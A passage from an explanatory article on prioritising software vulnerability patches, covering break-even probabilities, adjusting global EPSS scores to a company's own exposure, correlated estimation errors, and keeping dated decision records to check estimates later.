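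A range that contains the break-even point is not always worth narrowing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the true probability for C is 3% and an 80% chance that it is 0.5%. Learning which is correct would be worth only $200, because a wrong decision about C costs so little. It is cheaper to monitor such a flaw and wait. Leaving C unpatched has an expected loss of about $33 a day, and the team can patch it if new information raises the estimate above 2%.

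The range also matters when the same error could affect many flaws. Suppose a company has 100 flaws, each with a 2% chance of causing a $1 million loss. If the 2% is accurate and the flaws are independent, the company should expect two losses, and the chance of five or more is about 5%. But if all 100 estimates rest on the same mistaken assumption, and the true chances are either all 0.2% or all 5%, with the same probabilities as above, the expected number of losses is still two, but the chance of five or more rises to about 21%. A company that could survive four such losses but not five should care about this difference.

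### From a global probability to the company's own

The company can't use an EPSS score directly in this calculation, because the score covers attacks on anyone, not just on this company. If the 40% for flaw A were an EPSS score, and the company estimated a 10% chance that such attacks would reach and compromise its machine, its probability of compromise through A would be 4%. That is below A's break-even of 10%, so the company would drop A from the list.

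The local estimate only has to be precise enough to show whether it is above or below the break-even. With an EPSS score of 40%, patching A is worthwhile only if the chance that attacks reach and compromise the company's machine is above 25%, so the team does not need to know whether that chance is 5% or 10%. It can often tell which side of 25% the chance falls on by checking whether the vulnerable feature is switched on and whether anyone outside can connect to the machine. Anthropic recommends tools that check whether attackers can reach the vulnerable code.

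A company's risk can also be higher than the EPSS score indicates. Hellsten and colleagues attribute the very low scores of substation equipment to the difficulty of profiting from attacks on it. That difficulty does little to protect a grid operator whose likely attacker is a hostile state. The chance of an attack on one company cannot exceed the chance of an attack anywhere, but EPSS may underestimate that chance if its sensors record few attacks by states.

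### Records that allow later checking

A team can find out whether its estimates were any good only if it writes them down before it knows the outcome. Scores change from day to day and between versions, so looking them up later does not show what the team knew at the time. Martinuz and Ceravolo recommend reporting the date of the decision, the flaws under consideration, the source of each score and the rule for breaking ties. A record for flaw B might look like this, again with invented figures:

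| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw and machine | B, payment server |
| Scores on the decision date | EPSS 8% (version 5, 3 August 2026); CVSS 8.8 (National Vulnerability Database) |
| Chance that attacks reach and compromise this machine | 25% |
| Company's own probability | 2% in 30 days, range 0.2% to 5% |
| Loss, patch cost, break-even | $5 million, $20,000, 0.4% |
| Action | patched on 4 August |
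| Outcome | no sign of an attack in the logs up to 2 September |

The team should also record the flaws it decided not to patch, since these provide the clearest test of its probability estimates. If it left 400 flaws unpatched with an average estimated probability of attack of 0.5%, it should expect about two successful attacks. Eight attacks would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low, unless the attacks had a common cause.

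Patched flaws are harder to learn from because the patch prevents the event the team was trying to predict. If no attack succeeds afterwards, the patch may have stopped one, or nobody may have tried. Logs of failed attempts help to distinguish these cases. The CISA directive also requires agencies, for some flaws, to check whether an attacker broke in before the patch. This check is meant to find intruders, but the result is worth recording too, because it shows whether the patch came too late.
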